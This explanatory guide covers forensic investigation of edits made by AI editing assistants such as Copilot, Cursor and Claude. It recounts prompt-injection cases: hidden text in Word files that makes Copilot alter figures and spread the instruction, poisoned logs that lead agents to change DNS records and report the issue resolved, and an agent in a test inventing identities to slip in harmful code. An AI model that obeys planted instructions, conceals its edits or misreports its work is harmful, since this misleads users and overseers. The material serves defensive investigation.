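# Reconstructing and attributing AI-assistant edits after a compromise

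## What has to be established after an AI assistant changes a document

An AI editing assistant uses a language model to change documents, code or records on a user's behalf. Microsoft's Copilot does this in Word, and Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do it in software projects. When an edit turns out to be wrong or harmful, someone may have to find out which words or numbers changed, what led the assistant to change them, and whether anyone had the right to request the change. This reconstruction borrows from digital forensics, the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, which has long dealt with forged files and stolen accounts. Assistants add a difficulty because text in a file they only read can affect what they write in another.

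In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a food wholesaler asks the assistant in a word processor to tidy a draft agreement with a packaging supplier by making the headings consistent, capitalizing defined terms and repairing the numbering. The manager also attaches a price list that the supplier emailed, so that the assistant can check the product names. The assistant reads both files, makes about forty edits and reports that the agreement is ready. The manager scrolls through it, saves it and sends it for signature. The bank account number in clause 9, on payment, is now different from the one in the draft. Nobody notices until five weeks later, when the supplier asks why the first invoice is still unpaid. The wholesaler has paid it to the account in clause 9, and the manager remembers asking only for a tidy-up.

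### From request to saved file

The programmer Willison quotes an OpenAI insider who defines an agent as a model with instructions, tools and a runtime, which is the program that carries out tasks for the user. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it fetches the files, makes the edits and saves the result. The new account number therefore entered the agreement through six steps, each of which can leave a record in a different place.

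The first thing to establish is what the assistant was asked to do. The assistant's software combines the manager's words with standing instructions from the vendor and sends both to the model. Many assistants keep a session transcript, which is a saved record of the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results from one use of the assistant, in order. The transcript may be stored on the vendor's servers or on the user's computer, or it may disappear when the window closes. Some of this material survives on ordinary machines. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzed prompt logs that Cisco's security team Talos had collected from attackers' computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini.

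Next the assistant retrieves material, which here means the draft and the price list, as far as the manager knows. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* explains that Copilot for Word can work from a file the user attaches or, in a mode named Work IQ, search the user's OneDrive and select relevant documents on its own. Copilot also strips the formatting before passing the text to the model, so the model receives white text on a white page as ordinary text. A printout of the price list is therefore a poor record of this step. A good record would contain the text as the model received it, with the name and version of the source file.

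The model then produces output, usually proposed edits and some prose for the user. The transcript should include both. Readers tend to trust the prose too much. A sentence such as "I standardized the headings" is also generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches the edits.

The model proposes an edit through a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. In the supplier case, the call might name a text-replacement function, the place in clause 9 and the new string of digits. A log of these calls, with their contents, times and results, is the closest thing to a record of what the assistant attempted. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, calls for software outside the model to keep a second record of the decision to allow the call, the version of the policy behind that decision, and any human approval the policy required.

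The word processor then replaces the digits in the open document and, if tracked changes are switched on, marks the old text and the new. Vendors rely on this step as a safeguard. A Microsoft roadmap entry from February 2026, reproduced in cloudscout.one's *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026), describes Copilot as editing the document directly by default, with all changes "fully reviewable and reversible". A user facing forty edits can review clause 9, but the marked-up text alone cannot show whether this user did.

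The traces investigators know best come from saving the document. The file's metadata records details such as its author, dates and software. A cloud service may also keep a version history, which holds the document's earlier states in order, and an audit log, which lists who did what, when and to which resource. Even an accurate audit log can mislead, because an assistant often works under the user's own account. The entry would then show the purchasing manager modifying the agreement on a certain morning, just as if the manager had typed the digits by hand.

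To record the state of a file at a given moment, investigators compute a hash, a short fingerprint of its data. The common function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different result. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Different hashes don't prove that the text changed, because resaving a Word document can alter its metadata and therefore its hash.

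Putting these records in chronological order narrows the search, because the earliest one that contains the new account number limits where the number can have come from. Missing records quickly weaken this method. Without the transcript, investigators may be unable to tell a model's mistake from an outsider's planted instruction, because both can leave identical saved files.

### Five explanations for one changed number

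The user may have asked for the change. People forget instructions, and a loose request can cover more than its writer meant. For example, "Update the supplier's details from the attachment" would cover a new account number printed openly in the attached price list. A dishonest manager could also order the change and then blame the software.

The model may also have made an error, in which case nobody wanted the new number. It might have copied digits from another supplier's details or garbled a long string while reformatting the clause. Goli recounts a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and made up identities to win the maintainer's approval. Such conduct is hard to call a slip, but if no outsider dictated it, it belongs with error when sorting causes, because it arose from the model's own handling of its task.

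A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. An edit made this way is an injected change. Outsiders can plant instructions almost anywhere they can write. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe planting them in the description field of a €0.02 transfer, which the bank's assistant fetched when the customer asked about recent transactions. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that files and other context attached to code assistants can also carry planted instructions. A security adviser in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) also lists firewall logs, error trackers, support tickets and vendor bulletins as possible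 places for planted instructions.

Attackers and advertisers already plant such text outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Microsoft's researchers identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons tried to write lasting preferences into an assistant's saved memory. This matters for reconstruction because an instruction saved in memory can affect a later session, and none of that session's documents will contain it.

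Someone may instead have used a stolen account or a stolen token, a piece of data that software presents in place of a password. The intruder could edit the agreement directly or tell the assistant to do it. In September 2025 Cloudflare disclosed that an attacker had got into its Salesforce system, which holds customer records, by exploiting the system's link to Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft. The log shows which account made an edit, but several people or programs may use that account. Goli points out that agents running on shared service accounts or borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult.

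The last candidate is an attacker who compromised the assistant or one of its extensions. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes malware that poisons the configuration files that control coding assistants and spreads across an organization's repositories through the developers' tools. Every session then starts with the attacker's settings, even if the documents are clean.

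A single incident can involve more than one of these, as when planted text compromises an assistant. In 2025 researchers at AimLabs planted a message in Slack, the workplace chat service, and the coding assistant Cursor fetched it. CyberScoop reported that Cursor then altered its own configuration file and immediately ran the researchers' commands. An investigator needs to find both the message, to learn how the configuration was changed, and the altered configuration, which might otherwise stay in place.

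Model error and planted text are especially easy to mistake for each other. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the PDF also contained a planted sixth problem that readers could not see but text-extraction software could read, and both assistants solved it. Anyone comparing the answers with the printed quiz would have concluded that the model had invented the extra problem. Checking the answers for mistakes would not have exposed the planted text either, because the sixth answer was correct.

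The opposite mistake is to find hidden text and assume it caused the change. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, warns that templates, accessibility work, redactions and formatting errors also leave content that readers cannot easily see. Even a genuine planted instruction may have had no effect. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff in the United States who hid instructions in a court filing, in white 3-point type, telling any AI system to side with him. The judge revoked his electronic filing privileges for the attempt, but the article does not mention any AI system that followed the instructions.

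### Two demonstrations from 2026

Data scientist Håkon Måløy described the published case most similar to the supplier case in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (28 July 2026). Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that Copilot then used as source material for a quarterly report. Copilot halved every financial figure in the report. It also copied the instructions into the report as white text, so that they could affect the next document in the same way, and told the user about neither action, according to TechRadar.

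In this demonstration, the finished report itself contained a trace of the attack. Smith's screenshot shows the copied instruction selected near the bottom of the file. Such a trace helps, but it may lead back only to the document that passed the instruction on, because the instruction keeps spreading without the attacker's original file. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) adds that legitimate users create and edit all the documents involved, which makes the spread hard to trace. Smith found no public evidence that anyone had used the method against a real organization.

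An assistant's susceptibility changes with its version and the exact wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to test an explanation afterwards. Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. A first fix on 9 April stopped the original wording, but a new prompt that manipulated financial figures got through the same day. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July, and a day later Måløy reproduced the whole attack on GPT-5.6. Microsoft told reporters that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", while Måløy maintains that the wider class of attack still works. Both can be true if the fixes stopped particular prompts. If an investigator fed the price list to this month's assistant and saw no change in clause 9, that would be weak evidence about what happened in the spring.

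At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack that gets an AI agent to change settings. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that a user asked a Cursor agent to review security log entries containing planted text, and the agent altered a domain's address records so that website and email traffic could go to an attacker. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the firewall had blocked the attacker's request and logged it word for word, so the cause survived in plain text, but under an entry for an attack that had apparently failed. The agent then reported the issue as resolved. The researchers added that security software on the user's machine treats an agent's actions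 as authorized, so it may not raise an alarm.

### Change, cause, authorization and responsibility

An investigation of the supplier agreement has to produce four findings, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Comparing two versions of the document shows what changed, but not why. If the draft and the saved agreement both survive, anyone can establish that the digits in clause 9 differ, even if no records of the assistant remain.

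The cause of the change is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the price list does contain a hidden instruction to replace the account number. Investigators must still show that the instruction reached the model and that the model would have left clause 9 alone without it. A transcript can establish the first point but gives weaker support for the second, though a planted number identical to the new one in clause 9 would be strong evidence, provided the manager had not typed the same number. In Goli's view, without provenance (a record of where the agent's inputs came from), investigators can reconstruct what an agent did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it.

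A change is unauthorized if nobody entitled to make it asked for or approved it. Technical permission is not enough, because the assistant had permission to edit every clause. The cause does not matter either, so a model's mistake in clause 9 is as unauthorized as an edit made on an attacker's instruction. If company rules reserve changes to bank details for the finance department, such a change is unauthorized even when the manager explicitly asked for it. If the manager clicked "accept all" on forty edits, an approval is on record, but its worth depends on what the screen displayed and what the manager understood the click to mean.

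Deciding who is responsible is a judgment about duties, and it can remain open after the other findings are complete. An unknown outsider may have written the instruction, the manager attached the file, the vendor supplied an assistant that followed the instruction, and the wholesaler sent the money. Liability depends on contracts and law as well as the sequence of events, and more than one of them may be liable.

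## Preserving the evidence before it is lost

When the wholesaler learns of the unpaid invoice, five weeks after the edit, some records of that edit may already be gone. Services delete chats and old versions on a schedule, and people trying to repair the damage can destroy more records in an afternoon. Whoever takes charge should save the records before trying to explain clause 9.

### What to collect first

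Investigators usually collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first, following what is known as the order of volatility. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US standards agency NIST, also considers a source's likely value and the effort needed to obtain it.

When preserving evidence of an assistant's edits, investigators should collect temporary runtime logs first. These include the program's memory, its console output and debugging files that it may discard on exit. If the assistant ran in the cloud, its whole virtual machine may disappear when the task ends. A live session is nearly as fragile, because closing the window can lose an unsaved conversation. Somebody should record the screen while scrolling through the conversation and copy out the text, without typing a new prompt. Saved transcripts come next, since a user can delete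 one in seconds. Cloud audit logs usually last for months. Version histories may last longer but lose detail with age. Investigators can generally collect files and backups last, provided nobody edits the files and the backup system doesn't overwrite its older copies.

While one person captures the live session, an administrator should place a legal hold, which makes a service keep someone's data even if a user deletes it or it is scheduled for deletion. Microsoft stores copies of Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, and a hold on the mailbox suspends their permanent deletion. Chats that have vanished from the manager's screen may still be in the mailbox. Even under a policy of deleting messages after one day, final deletion can take 16 days.

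In June, Google added holds for its Gemini app to Vault, the tool its business customers use to retain and search data (Google, 2026). Until then, administrators could only search and export the chats. According to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, a new retention rule can take up to 24 hours to take effect, and Vault doesn't keep messages that users delete in the meantime. The manager therefore needs to be told plainly not to delete anything.

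If an intruder or the assistant is still changing files, stopping the changes matters more than preserving all the evidence. Disconnecting the computer from the network often stops them and leaves its memory intact, whereas switching it off wipes the memory.

### How long the records last

Records of the same edit can expire at different times. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default. For users with an E5 licence, it extends this to a year, but only for activity in Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and the sign-in service Entra. Microsoft logs Copilot activity as a separate category, so the record of Copilot's involvement could expire about six months before the record that the manager modified the agreement. Buying a better licence after the incident does not extend how long Microsoft keeps records already in the log.

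Older versions of a document can also be deleted automatically. By default, SharePoint and OneDrive keep up to 500 versions with no expiry date, and one editing session can create dozens, according to the Microsoft blog post *SharePoint Automatic Version History Cleanup (Intelligent Versioning)* (jeresmith, 2026). Many organizations may instead use the automatic setting that Microsoft recommends, which keeps all versions for 30 days, hourly versions until day 60, daily ones until day 180 and weekly ones after that, within the same limit of 500. If the manager saved the untouched draft and the tidied agreement within the same hour, the version with the original account number may be gone after five weeks. Versions deleted this way bypass the recycle bin, as Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive* explains, but a hold or retention policy suspends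 the limits.

How long Google keeps Gemini conversations depends on where the user had them. In the separate Gemini app, the default for work accounts is 18 months, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. If an administrator has switched history off, chats last up to 72 hours, according to Google's *Pre configure the Gemini app conversation history admin setting* (2025). Conversations in the side panel of Docs or Gmail are stored indefinitely by default, without Vault support at launch, according to a Google notice reposted by Devicebase. Each application has its own history, so a search in Gmail will miss what the user asked in Docs. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a six-month retention period for most Workspace logs, and administrators can neither extend that period nor delete the logs.

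The table also draws on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, last updated in October) and two current Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

| Vendor | Record | Kept by default | What can change the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot prompts and responses | No single fixed period | Retention policy, user deletion, holds |
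| Microsoft | Audit log | 180 days; one year for some E5 records | Licence, custom policy; up to 10 years with an add-on |
| Microsoft | SharePoint and OneDrive versions | Up to 500, no expiry | Automatic thinning, administrators' limits, holds |
| Google | Gemini app, work account | 18 months | Administrator: 3, 18 or 36 months, or off; Vault rules and holds |
| Google, via Devicebase | Gemini side panel in Workspace apps | Indefinitely | Administrator: 3 months, 18 months or 3 years; user deletion |
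| Google | Drive and Gemini log events | 6 months | Fixed |
| Google | Drive revisions of uploaded files, such as PDFs | Typically 30 days | Sooner past 100 revisions; longer if marked "Keep Forever" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security needs |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Set by the customer's administrators | Deleted chats go within 30 days |
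| OpenAI | API logs | 30 days | Nothing kept under zero retention |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise chats | Indefinitely | Custom period of at least 30 days; user deletion |
| Anthropic | API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days | Zero-retention agreement; up to 2 years if flagged as misuse |

The API rows apply when the editing tool comes from a third party, because an API is the connection through which another company's software uses a model. The tool's maker may keep its own logs for a different period. Vendors' cloud settings might not apply to the transcripts that coding assistants leave on a developer's computer.

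### Copying without changing

To preserve a computer's disk, examiners make a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes space the file system treats as empty. They normally connect the disk through a write blocker, which allows reading but prevents changes. An ordinary copy of a folder includes only the files that still exist and may change their dates.

A disk image cannot replace a missing version history. Joun, Lee and Park (2023), in *Data remnants analysis of document files in Windows*, explain that encryption, wiping tools and TRIM, which clears deleted data from solid-state drives, make it harder to recover deleted files from empty space. They installed Microsoft 365 on Windows 11, carried out ordinary actions on documents, deleted the files completely and searched for what remained. A deleted file's name can survive in places such as the Windows registry, but they found that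 changing a file's content left no separate trace. An image of the manager's laptop might therefore show that the draft existed but not which account number it contained.

An administrator has to export the records because a cloud customer has no disk to image, and should note the account, search terms, date range and time zone used. It's best to keep the export in the vendor's original format, because a screenshot or pasted table can drop identifiers that link an edit to a session.

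The collector should hash each item immediately and store the hash separately. If the hash still matches later, the copy has not changed since collection, although the file could already have been false when it was collected. Exporting the same chat again may produce a different hash if the service writes the export time into the file, so the collector needs to keep the first export.

The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence and what they did with it. ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence, says the record should include each item's unique identifier, who accessed it, when and where, and why anyone took it out of storage. If a change was unavoidable, the record should name the person responsible and justify the change. For example, capturing a computer's memory changes it, because the capture program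 occupies some of that memory. NIST's guide adds that examiners should work only on copies and keep the originals somewhere secure. A small company can do this with a spreadsheet and a locked drive, if people fill in the spreadsheet as they go.

### Well-meant actions that destroy evidence

Opening the agreement can alter the evidence, because many editors save automatically. A save changes the hash, and in SharePoint it can also delete old versions, because Microsoft trims those above the count limit when someone updates the file. It is safer to download the agreement, hash the download and open a duplicate with the assistant switched off.

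The wholesaler should save both versions of the agreement before restoring either. Restoring the old version corrects the account number, but on a local disk it may overwrite the altered version, the only file that shows the change. In SharePoint, the altered version normally stays in the history, but later trimming can remove it because it is now an old version.

Continuing the same chat mixes new material with the record of the original session. Any planted text is still in the conversation, so another prompt might set off another edit. Some assistants also replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. In Claude Enterprise, even opening a chat counts as activity and restarts its retention period. That may delay deletion, but the latest activity will no longer date from the incident, so investigators should note in the custody record that they opened the chat.

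The assistant's explanation of why it changed the number is, on its own, poor evidence of the cause. Like its summary of the edits, the explanation is not a record of what happened, and the wording of the question can shape it. The model has no log of its earlier processing, and in a fresh chat it may not have the original session either. If the explanation mentions hidden text in the price list, an investigator can check the file for it. If the manager has already asked the assistant, the exchange should go into the evidence with its real date, five weeks after the edit.

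Security staff can destroy the most evidence by cleaning up quickly. A team that finds a planted instruction may want to purge it from users' mailboxes. Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* describes a procedure in which administrators reapply holds only after the deletion. The data remains for at least a day before permanent deletion, and the user sees no change. Tightening privacy settings can also destroy evidence. When a Claude Enterprise owner shortens a retention period, anything older than the new limit is due for permanent deletion as soon as the owner saves the setting.

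### Keeping and deleting

A customer may have paid for a service that keeps no records. Under its zero-retention API terms, OpenAI never logs the prompts or the answers. A business that builds a contract editor on such a service will have a transcript only if it keeps its own.

Anthropic has restricted this option for its strongest models because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and later models in that line, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Eligible customers can get a temporary exception. OpenAI is testing another approach, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal, while the prompts stay on the customer's own systems or under encryption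 keys that the customer controls. Neither company designed these measures as an archive for customers, and 30 days would have passed before the packaging supplier complained.

Preserving evidence can conflict with users' deletion rights. European data protection law lets people have their personal data erased unless the data is needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. That exception is easier to invoke for the manager's chats from the week of the edit than for every employee's chats from the past year.

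A US court went much further in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

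In January, Wang had refused the newspapers' request for "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, the newspapers had argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant, and OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the data aside without an order.

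The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. OpenAI called the demand vastly overbroad and said it conflicted with the company's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that Wang refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order. District Judge Stein affirmed it on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

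The parties agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains that the newspapers had identified, wherever the requests came from. The dispute over the evidence continued, and the newspapers asked for sanctions in July 2026 (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

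An order like this would have done little to help the wholesaler. It could not restore logs deleted before May 2025 or create logs under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI also let only a small legal and security team access the preserved chats, and only to meet legal obligations. A company that may need its own chats therefore has to save them itself.

### First-day checklist

1. Stop any edits still in progress. In the supplier case, also call the bank about the payment.
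2. Write down who found the problem, when, and what anyone has done since, including opening the file or questioning the assistant.
3. Tell everyone involved to leave the agreement and the chat alone and to delete nothing. Keep the manager's computer switched on.
4. Place holds on the accounts and file stores involved, then check that they have taken effect. Pause version trimming and the overwriting of backups.
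5. Capture runtime logs and the open session. Leave memory capture to someone trained to do it.
6. Export the transcripts from every application the manager used, and copy any stored on the computer.
7. Export the audit logs from before the first draft up to today, with their time zone.
8. Download the draft, the altered agreement and every version between them. Save the price list together with the original email.
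9. Ask the assistant's vendor and the supplier in writing to preserve their records. Give account names, times and any session identifiers.
10. Hash each item on collection, store the originals read-only and start the custody record. Image the computer if its local files matter.

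## Reading the document file

With hashed copies of the draft, the altered agreement and the price list, an examiner can look inside the files. A .docx file is a zip archive, a single file that contains many smaller ones. Most of them are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of content with tags in angle brackets. On most computers, the examiner can open the archive by renaming a duplicate from .docx to .zip, then use a text editor to read details that Word does not show on the page.

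The main text is in `document.xml`, any comments are in `comments.xml`, and `settings.xml` lists the document's editing sessions. Most of the metadata is in two property files. `core.xml` records the author, the last person to save the file, the dates it was created, last changed and last printed, and a revision number. `app.xml` records the company, the software and the total editing time.

The examiner should unpack the price list as well. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) confirmed 21 ways the content a model receives from a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file can differ from what Office displays. The differences depended on the settings of the software that extracts the text as well as on the model. For example, one version of Anthropic's instructions to Claude for handling Word files, the *docx skill*, has Claude convert the file to plain text with tracked deletions included. Another version,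 *Docx*, uses the converter's default setting, which leaves them out. If the supplier had deleted a sentence from the price list with tracked changes on, Claude might still read that sentence under the first version but not the second.

### A changed account number in XML

If tracked changes were on and nobody has accepted them yet, clause 9 might look like this invented and slightly simplified fragment:

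```xml
1  <w:p w14:paraId="5A1C07E2" w:rsidR="00A41B7C" w:rsidRDefault="00A41B7C">
2    <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Pay all invoices to account </w:t></w:r>
3    <w:del w:id="41" w:author="Purchasing" w:date="2026-03-03T09:14:00Z">
4      <w:r w:rsidDel="006D20F3"><w:delText>20417735</w:delText></w:r>
5    </w:del>
6    <w:ins w:id="42" w:author="Purchasing" w:date="2026-03-03T09:14:00Z">
7      <w:r w:rsidR="006D20F3"><w:t>58830162</w:t></w:r>
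8    </w:ins>
9    <w:r><w:t>.</w:t></w:r>
10 </w:p>
```

- **Line 1** opens a paragraph and gives it an ID. The `rsidR` value is a revision identifier, or rsid, the number Word attaches to text to mark an editing session. Here it marks the session in which someone added the paragraph. `rsidRDefault` applies to any text inside that has no rsid of its own.
- **Line 2** is a run, Word's term for a stretch of text with the same properties. It has no rsid, so it belongs to session 00A41B7C.
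- **Lines 3 to 5** are a tracked deletion, with an author and a date. The old account number is still in the file, and `rsidDel` marks the session in which it was deleted.
- **Lines 6 to 8** are a tracked insertion by the same author in the same minute. The new number has the rsid 006D20F3, so both halves of the replacement belong to one session.
- **Lines 9 and 10** add the original full stop and close the paragraph.

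Accepting the changes removes the old number, the author and the date. The new number stays in an ordinary run, and its rsid is then the only sign in the clause that the digits came from a later session than the surrounding words.

The author field is weak evidence of who made a change. Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show “Author” for all changes?* explains that Word takes the name from its own options, where users can type what they like. Blom (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, points out that one person can also appear as several reviewers after working on different computers or in Word on the web. 3Sharp's *Microsoft Word track changes* shows that after Word's Document Inspector removes personal information from a file, Word replaces the names on new edits with "Author" every time the user saves.

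A fault in Word labelled some tracked formatting edits with the name of someone outside the user's organization. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had stopped the fault, but documents already affected could still show the wrong name.

The date also needs checking, because Word has often written the computer's local time followed by a Z, which normally means Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). An examiner who reads that time as UTC could place the edit an hour or more away from the matching entry in an audit log.

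### How Word assigns rsids

Each rsid is an eight-digit hexadecimal number, written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. Microsoft's *Rsid Class* reproduces the rules for rsids from ISO/IEC 29500, the international standard for Office files. Under these rules, a session begins and ends with any event that produces an editable file, such as saving or emailing the document. Each session must get a higher number than all earlier sessions in the same file. The software should generate the number randomly, based on the current time, so that two people who start from the same copy are unlikely to get the same value.

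Word does not always follow these rules, so sorting the numbers cannot establish the exact order of the edits. *The Generation of Revision Identifier (rsid) Numbers in MS Word* (Spennemann and Singh, 2024) describes a series of experiments showing that Word adds rsids to the list as a user edits and saves, and keeps the old values. But a new value can be higher or lower than any of the earlier ones.

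Johnson and Davies (2020) had earlier run into the same problem in *Using Digital Forensic Techniques to Identify Contract Cheating*. They tried several ways of sorting rsids into a timeline, and none worked. They also typed "Digital Forensics." into a new document, saved it, reopened it and changed the second word to "Evidence". The first session's rsid was 00CE3196 and the second's was 00694EF2. They describe this as an increase, but the second number is lower.

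A new rsid doesn't prove that anyone edited the text, either. Spennemann and Singh got one by saving an unedited file as RTF, an older document format, and by emailing an unedited file from within Word. Opening a document, reading it and closing it without saving produced none, so the rsids in the price list can't show whether the manager looked at it.

Some files have no rsids because a user or administrator has switched them off. Microsoft's *Options.StoreRSIDOnSave property (Word)* explains that Word stores them by default to make documents easier to compare and merge. They were not designed for the forensic use that examiners now make of them.

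### What rsids can show

Rsids are most useful for showing that two files have a common ancestor. The value from a document's first session, called the `rsidRoot`, must be identical in every copy, as Microsoft's *RsidRoot Class* explains. The standard gives an example of two files with the root 00464813 that also share the value 00455AAB. One file has one further value and the other has two, so somebody separated the copies, then saved the first once and the second twice. (Even in this example the root is higher than 00455AAB, although the first session should have the lowest number.)

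In the supplier case, the altered agreement should have the same root rsid as the draft and usually the draft's other rsids, plus at least one new value. If the digits in clause 9 have an rsid that is missing from the draft, they came from a later session. If all forty edits have that same rsid, they probably happened between the same two saves. Anything the manager typed by hand in that interval would have it too, so the rsid doesn't distinguish the manager's edits from the assistant's.

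Different roots are much less informative. Microsoft's product team wrote that with different roots, "you know nothing about the relationship between the two documents", even if all the other values match. The team's reply appears in Inchbald (2016), *DR 16-0014 — WML*, an email exchange about the standard.

Matching rsids can come from a shared template. Spennemann and Singh found that Word gives its templates their own rsids when a new installation first starts, and that every document made from such a template inherits them. They regard these rsids as signatures that can link documents. The link is weaker when a company distributes one template to all its staff, because unrelated documents from many computers could then share the same rsids.

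Rsids can also reveal pasted text. Johnson and Davies studied a case in which a ghostwriter who had not been paid told a British university that one of its students had bought an assignment, and the student confessed. The researchers had both versions of the assignment and built a tool that gives each rsid its own colour. Text written and revised over many sessions looks like a patchwork. Pasting replaces the original rsids with a single one for the whole paragraph, which appears as a solid block.

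The ghostwriter's version had 88 different rsids in 3,685 words, and the student's had 15 in 4,172. Only small corrections, such as fixed spellings and deleted spaces, broke up the student's blocks of colour. In a separate test, one researcher sent the other a 106-word passage with 12 rsids. After the recipient saved it and changed one word, it had three rsids.

Johnson and Davies found the coloured pages more convincing than the ratios, but they analyzed only one full case, and they already knew the answer. They also noted that an honest student might write an essay in one file and paste it into another. A clause that appears all at once under a single rsid could likewise have come from an assistant, a colleague's email or the manager's own notes.

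A small edit can change the rsids of text that nobody edited. In docxperiments' *Adding a Run*, a hobbyist's comparison of XML before and after a small edit, an existing paragraph's rsids and ID changed, and Word had split the word "without" across two runs. An examiner should therefore compare the words first, then use the rsids to explain the differences.

An rsid contains no name. Nobody can read a clock time from it either, because the rule for generating the number combines the current time with randomness. Inchbald, who was using rsids in his own work, told Microsoft that Word does not generate them from the date at all.

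### Editing inside Word and rewriting the file

An assistant can change a Word document in two ways, which leave different traces. It can work inside Word, which then saves the file much as it would after a person's edits. Or it can run a script that unpacks the archive, changes the XML and repacks it without opening Word.

Whether Copilot's edits in Word appear as tracked changes can depend on the date and the settings. In April, Hendrich's *Copilot in Word* (2026) announced that users could switch on tracked changes from Copilot, at first only in an early-access program on Windows. Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026) scheduled the general release for June and early July. According to Anthropic, the Claude for Word add-in records its edits as tracked changes when the user has selected that mode. It can also work through a document's comments and reply to each with a note on what it changed. Those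 replies can help an examiner find the edits, but they are no more reliable than the assistant's other summaries.

Knowing which author name each assistant leaves on its tracked changes would help with attribution. Digital Citizen's *What Is Claude for Word and How It Changes Document Work* reports that the name is "Claude", but Anthropic's guide does not confirm this. Microsoft's two announcements about Copilot don't give a name. In 2024, krash3000 asked on Microsoft's forum whether text attributed to "Microsoft Word" had come from Copilot, and the only reply did not answer.

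In the second method, which Anthropic's instructions for Claude describe in detail, Claude unzips the document, edits `document.xml` and zips the result. When it makes tracked changes this way, Claude or its script, rather than Word, fills in the author and date. The script can also replace text without marking the change. The instructions warn that this is "easy to do by accident and invisible in the accepted view" and include a program that checks for it.

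The rsids after such an edit depend on the script. One version of the instructions tells Claude to keep the original values on unchanged text and to use a new value suggested by the unpacking script. The new value looks like any other rsid but does not correspond to a session in Word. In the other version, a script named `merge_runs.py` first joins neighbouring runs so that Claude can find phrases that Word has split up.

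A third-party package on Tessl has a script of the same name, *merge_runs.py*, which deletes the rsids from every run in the document, including text that the assistant never edits. It leaves the rsids on paragraphs and the list of sessions in `settings.xml` alone, so a file with a long list of sessions and no rsids on any of its runs has probably been through a tool of this kind. Anthropic's instructions don't mention deleting rsids, so its own script may behave differently.

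Software libraries can also leave the document properties out of date. python-docx, a Python library for creating and editing Word files, doesn't change the last author, modification date or revision number when it saves an existing document, as python-docx's *Document objects* explains. The programmer has to update them. An agreement altered this way in March could still have a February modification date and list whoever saved the draft as its last author. New documents start with false details, such as the default author "python-docx", according to python-docx's design notes.

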